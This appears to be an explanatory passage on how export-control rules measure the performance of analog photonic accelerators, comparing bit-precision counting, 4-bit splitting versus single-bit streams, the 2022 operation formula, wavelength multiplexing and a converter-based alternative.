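A signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels corresponds to 8 bits of precision. If a weaker laser or a warmer chip lowers the ratio by 6 decibels, the same device has 7 bits. The operator can recover precision by repeating a calculation. Averaging four results halves random noise and adds one bit, but cuts the speed to a quarter.

An exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit inputs needs up to 23 bits, far more than a fast converter can deliver. The 2023 rule uses the bit length of the inputs and could therefore count precision that an analog core's output has lost. *LightMat-HP* (2026) presents an optical-electronic multiplier with configurable precision, so one device can have more than one bit length.

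*Scaling Analog Photonic Accelerators for Byte-Size, Integer General Matrix Multiply (GEMM) Kernels* (2024) explains that optical cores with a useful number of parallel channels can't handle more than about 4 bits. To multiply 8-bit numbers, designers therefore often split each one into two halves and combine the results of four 4-bit multiplications. *Green Light* (2026) uses simulation to compare this method with one that turns each number into a stream of 256 single bits and sends it 30 times as fast.

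The table shows the speed of one optical element times the bit length, in billions per second, depending on what the regulator counts.

| Method | Counting the small operations | Counting complete 8-bit multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit halves, 1 billion per second | 4 | 2 |
| Streams of single bits, 30 billion per second | 30 | 0.9 |

The streaming element is more than seven times as powerful by one count but less than half as powerful by the other. The existing rule uses the highest value a chip achieves at any bit length, so it would favour the first column and overstate what a buyer can do with the device.

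The 2022 rule avoided the argument by assigning 8 bits to every analog unit, but it counted operations oddly. A unit with N inputs counted as performing 2N − 1 operations, and each adjustable weight inside the unit counted as an input. A sum of 128 weighted inputs takes 128 multiplications and 127 additions, or 255 operations, but the formula gives 511 because it counts 256 inputs. On that reading, Lightmatter's processor would have scored about 1,050 instead of 524.

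The peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on how many colours of light the chip uses. In *Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System*, adding colours multiplied the number of operations without raising the chip's power consumption. The chip reached 125 billion operations per second with five colours, and 109 colours at the same rate per colour would give about 2,700 billion. The 2023 rule counts the "maximum value theoretically possible", which could be calculated from either all the colours the element can accept or only those for which the manufacturer has supplied lasers and detectors.

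A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by counting converters. Each colour needs its own detector and converter to turn its result into usable digital data, and a converter has a definite rate and resolution. For a simple grid, operations per second equal twice the number of inputs, times the number of outputs, times the conversion rate. Lightmatter's four grids reach 65.5 trillion operations per second at 500 million conversions per second on each output. The converter's resolution caps the bit length, even if noise makes some of those bits useless. This method would not work for an all-optical chain of cores, because one conversion at the end may follow any number of multiplications.
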